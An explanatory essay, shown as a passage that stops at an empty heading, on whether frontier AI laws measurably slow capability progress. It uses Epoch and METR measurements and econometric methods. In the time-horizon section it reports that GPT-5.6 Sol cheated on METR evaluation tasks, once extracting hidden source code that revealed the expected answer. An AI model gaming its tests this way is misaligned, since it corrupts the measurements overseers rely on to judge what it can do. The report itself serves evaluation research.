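# Whether AI regulation measurably slows frontier capability progress

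## The laws, the frontier and how capability is measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, China, the European Union and several US states have adopted laws that put duties on these developers. Older laws also apply to them, especially the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US federal government has opposed state rules because it fears a chilling effect on AI development. Defenders of the rules reply that the companies already do most of what the rules require. Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome a law that slowed it.

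Each of these views depends on a belief about how fast frontier capability would have grown without the law. Frontier capability here means the best performance any model has reached, whether or not the public can use it. Testing that belief requires some knowledge of how developers build models, how model capability is measured, and when the laws began to apply.

### How developers make a frontier model

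Development starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text, code and images, much of it from the web, through a neural network on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how an input turns into an output, to make the next predictions slightly better. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations this process takes, counted in FLOP, to define which models they cover. The data also matter legally, because text from the web contains personal information and copyrighted work.

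A pretrained network can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and the developer can run enormous numbers of attempts. It also produced reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first in September 2024. Developers use similar methods for alignment, which is training a model to follow its users' intentions and refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment as the work behind the company's September 2026 flagship.

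Developers test a model during and after training. They score it on benchmarks (standard sets of problems), probe it for dangerous skills such as hacking, and look for misbehaviour. Some also let outsiders test it. In June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested the model. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" variant and the raw chain of thought, the text the model generates on the way to an answer. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, and METR cautioned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

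A developer's own staff use a model before its release, often well before. This internal deployment includes writing code and running experiments for the next model, so a model can add to capability before any customer has seen it. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had used both models internally, and that the stronger one was the first it had released outside the company at its own "High" level for AI self-improvement.

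Release comes last and usually happens in steps. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organizations, then to paying ChatGPT users and businesses using its API. A model's capabilities are therefore older than its release date suggests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once the best models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, their scores no longer show which is more capable. The research organization Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so Epoch can estimate which of two benchmarks is harder by comparing results from models tested on both. Models that do well on harder benchmarks get higher scores. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5.

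| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The first four scores come from a table by Epoch AI, and the last comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores shift by up to about a point between editions as Epoch adds results and revises its method. Other editions have GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. GPT-6 Astra has since lost the lead or come to share it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts those two models at the top of the index.

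The estimated growth rate depends a little on the starting date. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier since the first reasoning models of September 2024 rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds growth of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. The frontier gained 16 points in just under thirteen months from GPT-5 to Astra, which is the same pace. A slowdown would therefore appear as growth below 14 to 15 points a year, or roughly 1.2 a month.

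Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, a range the frontier takes about five months to cover at that rate. If a law delayed one model by six weeks, the effect would be smaller than the uncertainty in that model's score. A trend through many models is steadier. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's new statistical method, which has better-justified uncertainty estimates.

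An average score can also obscure differences between skills. Astra scores 170 on the mathematics part of the index but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

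A larger problem for measuring the effect of regulation is that the public index covers only models that Epoch can test or find scores for. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was the scores of three unreleased models that were better than anything the public had seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

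The strength of the finding is hard to judge from outside. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), acknowledges that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The philosopher Toby Ord reads the visible scores as a speed-up of only about 1.4 times, because Mythos came from a much bigger training run and such runs tend to bring a one-off gain. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller against rival companies' models than against its own past, which could mean that it was partly catching up. One laboratory can speed up without advancing the frontier by the same amount. Still, the frontier's pace may have changed without the public record showing it, and a slowdown could go unrecorded just as easily.

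### Why METR's time horizon is a weaker yardstick

The other widely cited measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. METR pays skilled contractors to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and records their times. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's horizon was then 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

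Such a curve needs tasks that the model fails, and METR ran short of them. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, contained 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. Only five were sixteen hours or longer, according to the technology news site The Decoder. When Claude Mythos Preview had a measured horizon of at least sixteen hours in the spring, METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above that length are unreliable. It had already cautioned in March that the human times are uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

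The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, was even harder to estimate because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) when it left those attempts out. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

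In November METR updated its time horizon chart. The new measurements, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use a wider suite of tasks. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The newest models can thus be measured again, at least on work with checkable answers. They did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

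METR's time-horizon series is hard to use for laws that began to apply in 2025 and 2026. The old task suite stopped giving reliable values in the spring of 2026, and the newest readings depend on long tasks whose human completion times METR has at least partly estimated. The ECI has a continuous record through the same months, so it is the better main measure, with the time horizon as a rough check.

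### The laws and their dates

The table lists the laws whose effect on the frontier is most disputed. The Illinois date is the date of approval, not of entry into force.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | 25 May 2018 | Have a legal basis for using personal data, use no more than necessary, respect people's rights over their data |
| Interim measures on generative AI services (China) | 15 August 2023 | Use lawful training data, keep banned content out of answers, undergo a security assessment if the service can sway public opinion |
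| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (EU) | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Document the model, summarize its training data, respect copyright; for models with systemic risk, also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
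| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Approved by June 2026 | Publish a safety framework, submit to evaluation by an outside party |

The laws differ in which developers they cover and in whether they apply to training or only to release. There are also US executive orders, which have changed with the administration.

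The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaches until August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the rules began to apply, so its ECI of 150 is a convenient baseline for the European case. Many developers rely on the voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that signing the Code offers a clearer way to demonstrate compliance, and that a company that declines may face closer scrutiny.

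In 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The postponement covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used for purposes such as hiring, education, policing or medical devices. The deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, so news of a "delay to the AI Act" can mislead. Even for high-risk systems, the change did little except allow more time, according to Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), because many of the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow remain unfinished.

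The American laws on the list are milder than some of the proposals that failed. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed in this way, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The American record can therefore provide evidence of how light rules affect frontier progress, but little evidence of how strict ones would.

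## What it means for a law to slow the frontier

If a law makes a company wait six weeks before selling a finished model, customers get the model six weeks late, but the capability is not delayed, because the company's engineers can use the model in the meantime. METR's study of Anthropic gives an idea of how much work a model can do before release. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind Anthropic's recent speed-up were unreleased and finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable model estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These self-reports are poor evidence of how much faster the research went, but they show that staff were relying on a model that no customer could buy.

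A late release can still affect later capability, because sales pay for chips and researchers. This effect is probably small for a delay of a few weeks, since most customers would just pay later.

If a law delays capability progress, the delay can be fixed or it can grow. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 ECI points a year, a one-off delay of d years leaves the frontier 14d points behind where it would otherwise be, however much time passes. For a six-week delay, the shortfall is 1.6 points. If a law instead cut growth by a tenth, to 12.6 points a year, the shortfall would be 1.4 points after one year and 7 after five. The two effects are almost the same after one year, but after five the shortfall from slower growth is more than four times as large.

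A tax on AI chips can delay growth in computing power without lowering the growth rate. Suppose a lab's fixed budget buys twice as much computing power every year, and a new tax doubles the price of chips. The lab reaches each level of computing power a year late, but its computing power still doubles every year. To slow the growth, the government would have to keep raising the tax or cap the yearly increase in computing power.

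A law can also set one lab back a long way without slowing the frontier, if another lab is just as advanced.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that regulation measurably slows frontier capability holds only if all of these are true:

1. The law reaches the development of frontier models, and not just their release.
2. Compliance takes time or a scarce input away from that development.
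3. Developers cannot work around the law.
4. No other lab fills the gap.
5. The effect is large enough to see.

A law may have little effect on frontier development if its duties apply only at release, because a lab can start on a model's successor before then. The best counterargument is that developers plan for release from the beginning. For example, a duty to respect copyright, such as the one in the AI Act, can change which data a lab collects long before training starts.

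Compliance always costs money, but it need not delay a lab's work. A policy team can write a safety framework during a training run without changing when the run ends. A legal duty delays work only if the next step has to wait for it, or if it uses people or chips that the lab cannot easily replace. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that disputes the case for deregulation, describes the opposing argument that every dollar spent on assessments and paperwork is a dollar taken from building models. That may well be true of a start-up that depends on venture capital, but it is less convincing for the largest labs, which already do much of what current laws require.

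Developers may also be able to move. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development into countries with little oversight. A country whose law drives a lab abroad loses the lab but does little to slow the frontier, because the lab continues to build models elsewhere. However, moving takes time, particularly for a company that depends on large data centres, so a law could slow the frontier during the move.

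Rivals have often overtaken the leading model quickly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

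Those figures count models, but a law applies to companies. Epoch AI's table of scores contains 17 successive leaders after GPT-4, ending with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In eight of the 17 changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI held first place continuously from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026, using four models. A rival was therefore a less reliable substitute than the seven-week figure suggests.

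Even if a law slows every leading American lab, competitors in other countries limit how far it sets back the frontier. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Several of the strongest come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot. Its Kimi K3, released in July, scored 157.3, about five points below Claude Fable 5. If American labs stopped work entirely and Chinese labs continued at the frontier's usual pace, the Chinese labs would catch up in four or five months. After that, more delay at American labs would not set the frontier back any further.

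That calculation may overestimate the followers. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whom Abiri cites, point out that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Chinese labs might slow down once they had nobody to follow.

Finally, a law's effect can be too small to detect, so an unchanged trend cannot rule out a small slowdown. The effect of a six-week delay would be lost in the uncertainty around one model's score. A trend through many models would be steadier, but measuring the law's effect would still require an estimate of how fast the frontier would have advanced without it.

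### What happens when a law holds back the leader

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 when it came out on 9 June 2026, and its nearest rival, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7. Suppose a law had delayed Fable 5 by six weeks. Until 21 July, the best public model would have been GPT-5.5 Pro, which was 0.8 points behind, or about three weeks of normal progress. The gap would have closed when Fable 5 came out, and a later model such as GPT-6 Astra could have had the same release date and score as it would have without the delay. Averaged over a year, the loss is less than a tenth of a point.

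Even the 0.8-point difference may not be real, because the intervals around the two scores overlap almost completely. In another edition of the index, Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0, so holding Fable 5 back would not have lowered the public frontier.

The loss is larger when the leader has no close rival. If a law had held back both versions of GPT-5.5 for six weeks from 23 April, the best public model would have been OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 3.2 points lower. Anthropic's best model at the time scored lower still.

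In the third row of the table, a law delays every lab's releases by six weeks, but each lab can use its new model internally in the meantime. In the last row, the law also forbids internal use. That row assumes that a new generation of models normally takes 26 weeks and adds 7 points, and that all work on the next generation stops during the wait.

| What the law does | Loss to the public frontier | Loss to frontier capability |
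|---|---|---|
| Holds back Claude Fable 5 for six weeks | 0.8 points for six weeks | None |
| Holds back both GPT-5.5 models for six weeks | 3.2 points for six weeks | None |
| Delays every lab's releases by six weeks | 1.6 points while the law lasts | None |
| Bars every lab from using or releasing a new model for six weeks | Widens by 2.6 points a year | Widens by 2.6 points a year |

In the last row, the delay slows growth because it repeats with every generation. Each 7-point step takes 32 weeks instead of 26, so growth falls from 14 points a year to 11.4. Assuming that work stops completely during each delay is extreme, since researchers would go back to their older tools.

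METR's estimates allow a rough correction. METR put Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times its earlier rate, and 80,000 Hours reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Without any AI help, Anthropic would therefore work at about 1.2 times the earlier rate, and in six weeks at that pace it would lose a little over two weeks of progress. If every lab were in the same position, the gap would widen by about 1.1 points a year instead of 2.6. The true figure should be even lower, because most labs would still have their previous model.

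A fixed wait slows progress more when the development cycle is shorter. According to 80,000 Hours, people at the labs expect cycles to shorten because a stronger model does more of the research, so its successor arrives sooner and does even more. Anthropic has already shortened the time between its releases. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, five months after Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 came in between. If a full generation took 11 weeks, a six-week stoppage would reduce the pace by 35%, compared with 19% for a 26-week generation.

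If all labs stopped once for six weeks and then resumed where they had left off, every later level of capability would arrive six weeks late, even if progress was accelerating. But the shortfall in points on any given date would grow as progress sped up, from 1.6 points at 14 points a year to 3.2 at 28. In practice, the labs might make up some of the time, because chip factories would have kept running during the stoppage.

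### The positions in the dispute

American politicians and companies that oppose regulation usually cite competition with China. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the United States should beat China through innovation and avoid "European-style regulations". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, claimed that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies. OpenAI told the government that state rules could weaken the country's competitiveness and security, and Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models.

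People who argue that regulation would give China the lead assume that American labs would lose time and that Chinese labs would overtake them. If Chinese labs did take the lead, a long delay to the world's frontier would be less likely. Someone can consistently believe that a law would badly hurt the United States but barely change when the world gets a given capability.

Abiri rejects this case for deregulation, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that rules cause enough delay to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer. He disputes the first by citing Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a public ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If that pattern holds, it supports the view that other labs soon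 fill a gap.

His evidence that rules cause little delay comes mostly from other industries. The US drug regulator's median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Britain's financial regulator cut authorization times by 40% for firms in its "sandbox", a supervised trial of new products. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.

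Little of this bears directly on frontier AI. The drug figures compare slow review with faster review, but a developer that currently faces no review would have to wait even for a fast one. The sandbox comparison covers firms that the regulator supervised closely, and its most striking figure, 6.6 times as much later investment, applies only to firms that completed their tests successfully and might have done well anyway.

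One of Abiri's own examples, however, shows regulation delaying a release. Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited about six months for a mandatory security assessment, though most leading Chinese models later passed in weeks. Abiri uses the case to show that Chinese companies face real rules too. He accepts that bad rules cause harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He concludes that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one, which is compatible with some AI laws slowing progress.

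Others go further and argue that clear rules can speed up investment. A company that knows what the law requires can plan for it, whereas uncertainty about future rules may lead it to wait. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, on whom Abiri draws, blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and to a lesser extent on privacy and competition law. OpenAI has listed regulatory clarity among the factors developers consider when deciding where to train models. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets. Investment in a country is also an indirect measure of frontier progress, since much of the money goes to companies that only use AI.

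Some people want regulation because it might slow AI down. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naively extrapolating Anthropic's acceleration gives superintelligence within a year if the gains compound. thezvi thinks such a fast outcome would probably go very badly and writes that "we could stop the labs." A rule that only delays releases achieves little for this group, because the acceleration they fear happens inside the companies. They need rules that cover internal use, preferably in every country with a leading lab.

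Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked AI labs to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed his call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. If the labs slowed down by agreement, a later law with the same limits would have almost no measurable effect, because the frontier would already have slowed.

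## How the effect of a law on capability could be estimated

To measure how much a law slowed the frontier, a researcher must compare the best AI model's score on a given date with what the best score would have been without the law. Nobody can observe the second score, so economists estimate it from places where the law did not apply, from the years before the law, or from a model of what determines the score.

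### Comparing the regulated with the unregulated

The most common method is difference-in-differences. The researcher finds one group that the law covers and another that it does not, measures both before and after, and calculates

effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

T is the average for the group covered by the law (the "treated" group), C is the average for the control group, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after the law. The control group's change serves as an estimate of how much the treated group would have changed without the law. This estimate is valid only if the two averages would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

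The formula can mislead, as research spending shows. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compares 2018–20, the three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with 2021–23. Spending rose from 2.13% to 2.22% of GDP in the EU and from 3.21% to 3.55% in the United States. The formula gives an estimated effect of −0.25 percentage points, but the gap was already widening at about the same pace before the proposal, by 0.28 points between 2015–17 and 2018–20. Tomić and Dragičević describe a gradual widening since 2005, but their averages put the gap at 0.80 points in 2015–17, no wider than in 2005. Almost all of the widening came later, in years that also include the start of the GDPR.

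Tomić and Dragičević's main test of the EU AI Act uses applications to the European Patent Office. In 2021, EU applicants filed 97.9% more core AI patent applications than their 2016–20 average, compared with 78.6% more for American applicants and 102.3% more for the rest of the world. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the Act did not suppress innovation. This is weak evidence about the Act because the comparison ends in 2021, when the Act had only been proposed and none of its duties applied. The EU was also spending heavily on chips and digital research. Because its regulation and industrial spending were so closely correlated (above 0.95), Tomić and Dragičević attribute the result to the two combined.

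The effect on the frontier is harder still to estimate, because the frontier is the best score of any lab anywhere, which leaves no control to compare it with. A researcher could compare labs instead, but a law's effect on a lab can differ from its effect on the frontier. Suppose that without the law's influence, lab A would have scored 166 points and lab B, in a country that does not have the law, would have scored 165. If the law lowers only A's score, by three points, the comparison correctly gives −3 for A, but the frontier falls by only one point, because B now leads. If B follows the same rules to keep its customers in the regulated region, both labs lose three points and the comparison gives zero, although the frontier has fallen by three.

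Scholars call worldwide compliance with EU rules the Brussels effect. It would contaminate a control group of labs that the law does not cover, but according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, it is too early to test whether the AI Act has had such an effect. Rivalry also contaminates the control group, since a lab that the law does not cover may win customers and staff from one that it does.

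Synthetic control replaces the single control group with a weighted average of several places without the law. The researcher chooses the weights, which must be non-negative and sum to one, to make the average track the treated place as closely as possible before the law. The gap between the two after the law is the estimated effect. To judge whether this gap is unusual, the researcher repeats the procedure as if each of the other places had passed the law, and ranks the results.

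Tomić and Dragičević matched AI's share of EU patents with a weighted average of other countries' shares, in which the US counted for half and Britain, South Korea and Switzerland for less. After the proposal, the EU's share was 3.8 percentage points above this weighted average. That gap ranked seventh of twelve, for a p-value of 0.583. This shows no sign of harm, but the test could hardly have detected any. The p-value is the rank divided by twelve, so even a first-place rank would have given 0.083, above the usual 0.05 threshold. They had only one year of data after the proposal and do not rely on this test alone.

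A mixture of other countries also cannot reproduce the leading country, because their average is always below the leader's level. Tomić and Dragičević found that no combination of countries matched the EU's green technology record before 2019, so they did not treat the later gap as an effect. The United States would pose the same problem in frontier AI.

### Looking for a break in the trend

Without a control group, a researcher can use the frontier's own past. An interrupted time series fits a trend with a possible break at the date of the law:

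score = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − t₀)·D

Here t is time in years, t₀ is the date of the law, and D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The coefficient b is the growth rate before the law, c is the sudden shift in level at t₀, and d is the change in the growth rate after it. A one-off delay of six weeks would give c = −1.6 and d = 0. A law that cut growth by a tenth would give d = −1.4.

A naive regression attributes to a law the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, a month before the date Epoch AI gives for the acceleration in frontier progress, so the regression would imply that the Act nearly doubled the pace of AI progress. Reasoning models, which arrived that September, are a much more likely cause. There are too few laws for such coincidences to average out.

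Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, used six years of data on approvals, patent filings and venture funding to compare medical devices that contain AI before and after the Act's announcement. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that in the OECD data the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. Medical devices already needed approval before the Act, so the finding is weak evidence of the Act's effect on labs that train general-purpose models.

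Companies may also react before a law applies, so the period before that date may already show some of the law's effect. Tomić and Dragičević counted the EU's policy documents on AI from 2005 to 2023 and found that the running total predicted AI patents much better than the Act's own date did. They infer that firms respond to early signals, but it could equally be that both counts rose during the deep-learning boom. The AI Act has at least four plausible start dates: the proposal in 2021, the vote in 2024, the first duties on general-purpose models in 2025 and the first possible fines in 2026. The GDPR also has more than one, and NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) charts investment against both the law's announcement and its start.

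An event study of share prices uses investors' anticipation of a law's effects. If investors learn of a law on a particular day, share prices should reflect its expected cost within days. The researcher estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, subtracts the return this predicts from the actual return, and adds up the differences over a short window. The method requires news that surprises investors and companies whose shares are publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded when the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in 2025.

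*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an IMF study, found that companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher stock returns around the April 2021 proposal of the EU AI Act. Investors may have expected them to cope with the rules better than their rivals. But share prices reflect expected profit, and a law that shelters a company from competitors can raise its profits while slowing everyone's research. The proposal also came nineteen months before ChatGPT, when few investors were thinking about frontier language models.

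Researchers can also compare a model's release dates in two countries with different rules. This can measure, to the day, how much later customers in one country got the model, but not whether the rules slowed capability progress.

### The smallest effect that would show

At 14 points a year, the frontier gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index every 26 days (365 ÷ 14). Epoch's revisions move scores by up to about a point, so a one-off delay of less than a month could appear or disappear when Epoch next re-estimates the index. A comparison based on a single model is much less reliable, because one score can be off by about three points.

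Slower growth accumulates, so it becomes easier to see with time. The standard error of a growth rate estimated from n evenly spaced scores over T years is approximately

σ√12 ÷ (T√n)

where σ is the typical error in one score. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro implies a σ of about 1.8 points, and the lead on the index has changed hands about seven times a year. With these values, the smallest slowdown that would count as statistically significant at the 5% level is:

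| Data after the law | Smallest significant slowdown | Share of normal growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.6 points a year | 33% |
| 2 years | 1.6 points a year | 12% |
| 3 years | 0.9 points a year | 6% |

A true slowdown of these sizes would pass the test only about half the time. The figures are also optimistic because they assume that the errors in different scores are unrelated and that growth without the law would have been exactly 14 points a year. Epoch's two estimates of recent growth, 14 and 15 points, already differ by about 7%, so the choice of baseline could produce an apparent slowdown of that size. If AI systems have meanwhile begun to speed up research, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, the trend could rise even if a law slowed the labs considerably.

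### A well-estimated case: the French 50-employee rule

Researchers can test a law's effect more clearly when it applies only above a certain size. If companies want to avoid the law, an unusually large number will stay just below the threshold, and researchers can use this bunching to estimate how much the law costs them. French labour law becomes much stricter at 50 employees, when a company must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. France has about three times as many companies with 40 to 45 employees as with 50 to 55.

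*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, *American Economic Review*, 2023) used this 50-employee threshold to measure the effect of regulation on patents. The study followed 182,347 French companies from 1994 to 2007, all with between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data. The share of companies that patented generally rose with size, but it fell sharply just below 50 employees. Above 50 it rose again, more slowly than before.

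Companies near the law's threshold might differ from others in ways unrelated to the law, so the economists looked at what happened when demand for a company's products grew for reasons outside its control. They measured the growth in other countries' imports of each product, excluding imports from France, and weighted it by what each company had exported at the start. For example, a French company that already exported cars to China would have gained from the Chinese boom whatever its own plans were.

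On average, a 10% larger market raised patenting by about 1.1%. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less than their size would predict (a coefficient of −5.7, with a standard error of 2.2). They apparently passed up chances to innovate because growth would have taken them over the 50-employee threshold.

To get from these companies to the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues built a structural model, a set of equations for how companies choose their research spending. They treated the regulation as a tax τ on the profits of companies with 50 or more employees. In the model, patenting rises with size more slowly above the line than below it, by a ratio of

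(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1))

where η describes how quickly extra research spending runs into diminishing returns. The measured ratio was 0.949. With η = 1.5, taken from earlier research, the implied tax is 2.6%. The model then gives a 5.7% loss of total innovation, enough to lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. Four-fifths of the loss comes from companies innovating less at a given size. About a tenth comes from fewer new companies, and another tenth from the combined effect of lower innovation and a shift towards smaller companies.

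The evidence that there is an effect is much stronger than the evidence for its size. Aghion and colleagues get a loss of 9.2% if η is 1.3 and 2.9% if it is 2. Sampling error in the two slopes alone spreads the middle half of the estimates from about 1% to 10.5%. The slopes differ by less than one standard error, so the 5.7% figure alone cannot rule out a loss of zero. The stronger evidence is the response to demand, which implies a loss of about 14% for exporting manufacturers.

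The loss was also confined to minor inventions. The economists found no significant effect near the threshold among the 10% of patents most cited by later patents. Their explanation is that crossing the threshold is worthwhile for a big improvement but not for a small one. If frontier AI worked the same way, a light rule would prevent some refinements but few breakthroughs. However, companies with fewer than 100 employees are a poor guide to labs that spend billions.

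The French study had thousands of companies on each side of a fixed threshold, under the same government and in the same years. A researcher could similarly look for training runs that stop just short of a compute threshold, but very few developers train models near that size.

### Research inputs and forecasts

A structural model could also estimate effects too small to detect in the trend. The researcher would measure the research inputs a law diverts to compliance, such as staff hours or chips, and multiply by how strongly progress depends on them. In the French model, innovation rises with research spending raised to the power 1/η. If compliance work takes 3% of a lab's research budget, its progress falls by between 1.5% and 2.3%, depending on η. At the frontier's pace, this is 0.2 to 0.3 points a year if every leading lab is affected equally. The gap would reach one point after three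 to five years.

An estimate based on the French parameters is reliable only if they hold for AI labs, which nobody has shown. A lab short of chips loses almost nothing when compliance takes up its lawyers' time, but it could lose a lot if mandatory tests used chips it needs for experiments. AI systems now do part of the research, which changes how much a lost staff hour slows progress. The companies have the data that would settle this.

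Conditional forecasts can estimate a law's effect without historical data on that law. Before a vote, forecasters predict how frontier models will score on capability tests in two years, both if the law passes and if it fails. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect. Only one prediction can be checked, so the other has to be judged by the forecaster's record on other questions.

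The wording of the forecasting question can also distort the estimate. Legislators are more likely to pass a strict law after an alarming jump in capability, so a careful forecaster might predict 172 points if the law passes and 170 if it fails, even while believing that the law slows progress. To avoid this, the question has to hold fixed everything that happened before the vote, which is difficult to do in one sentence.

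### How much evidence to ask for

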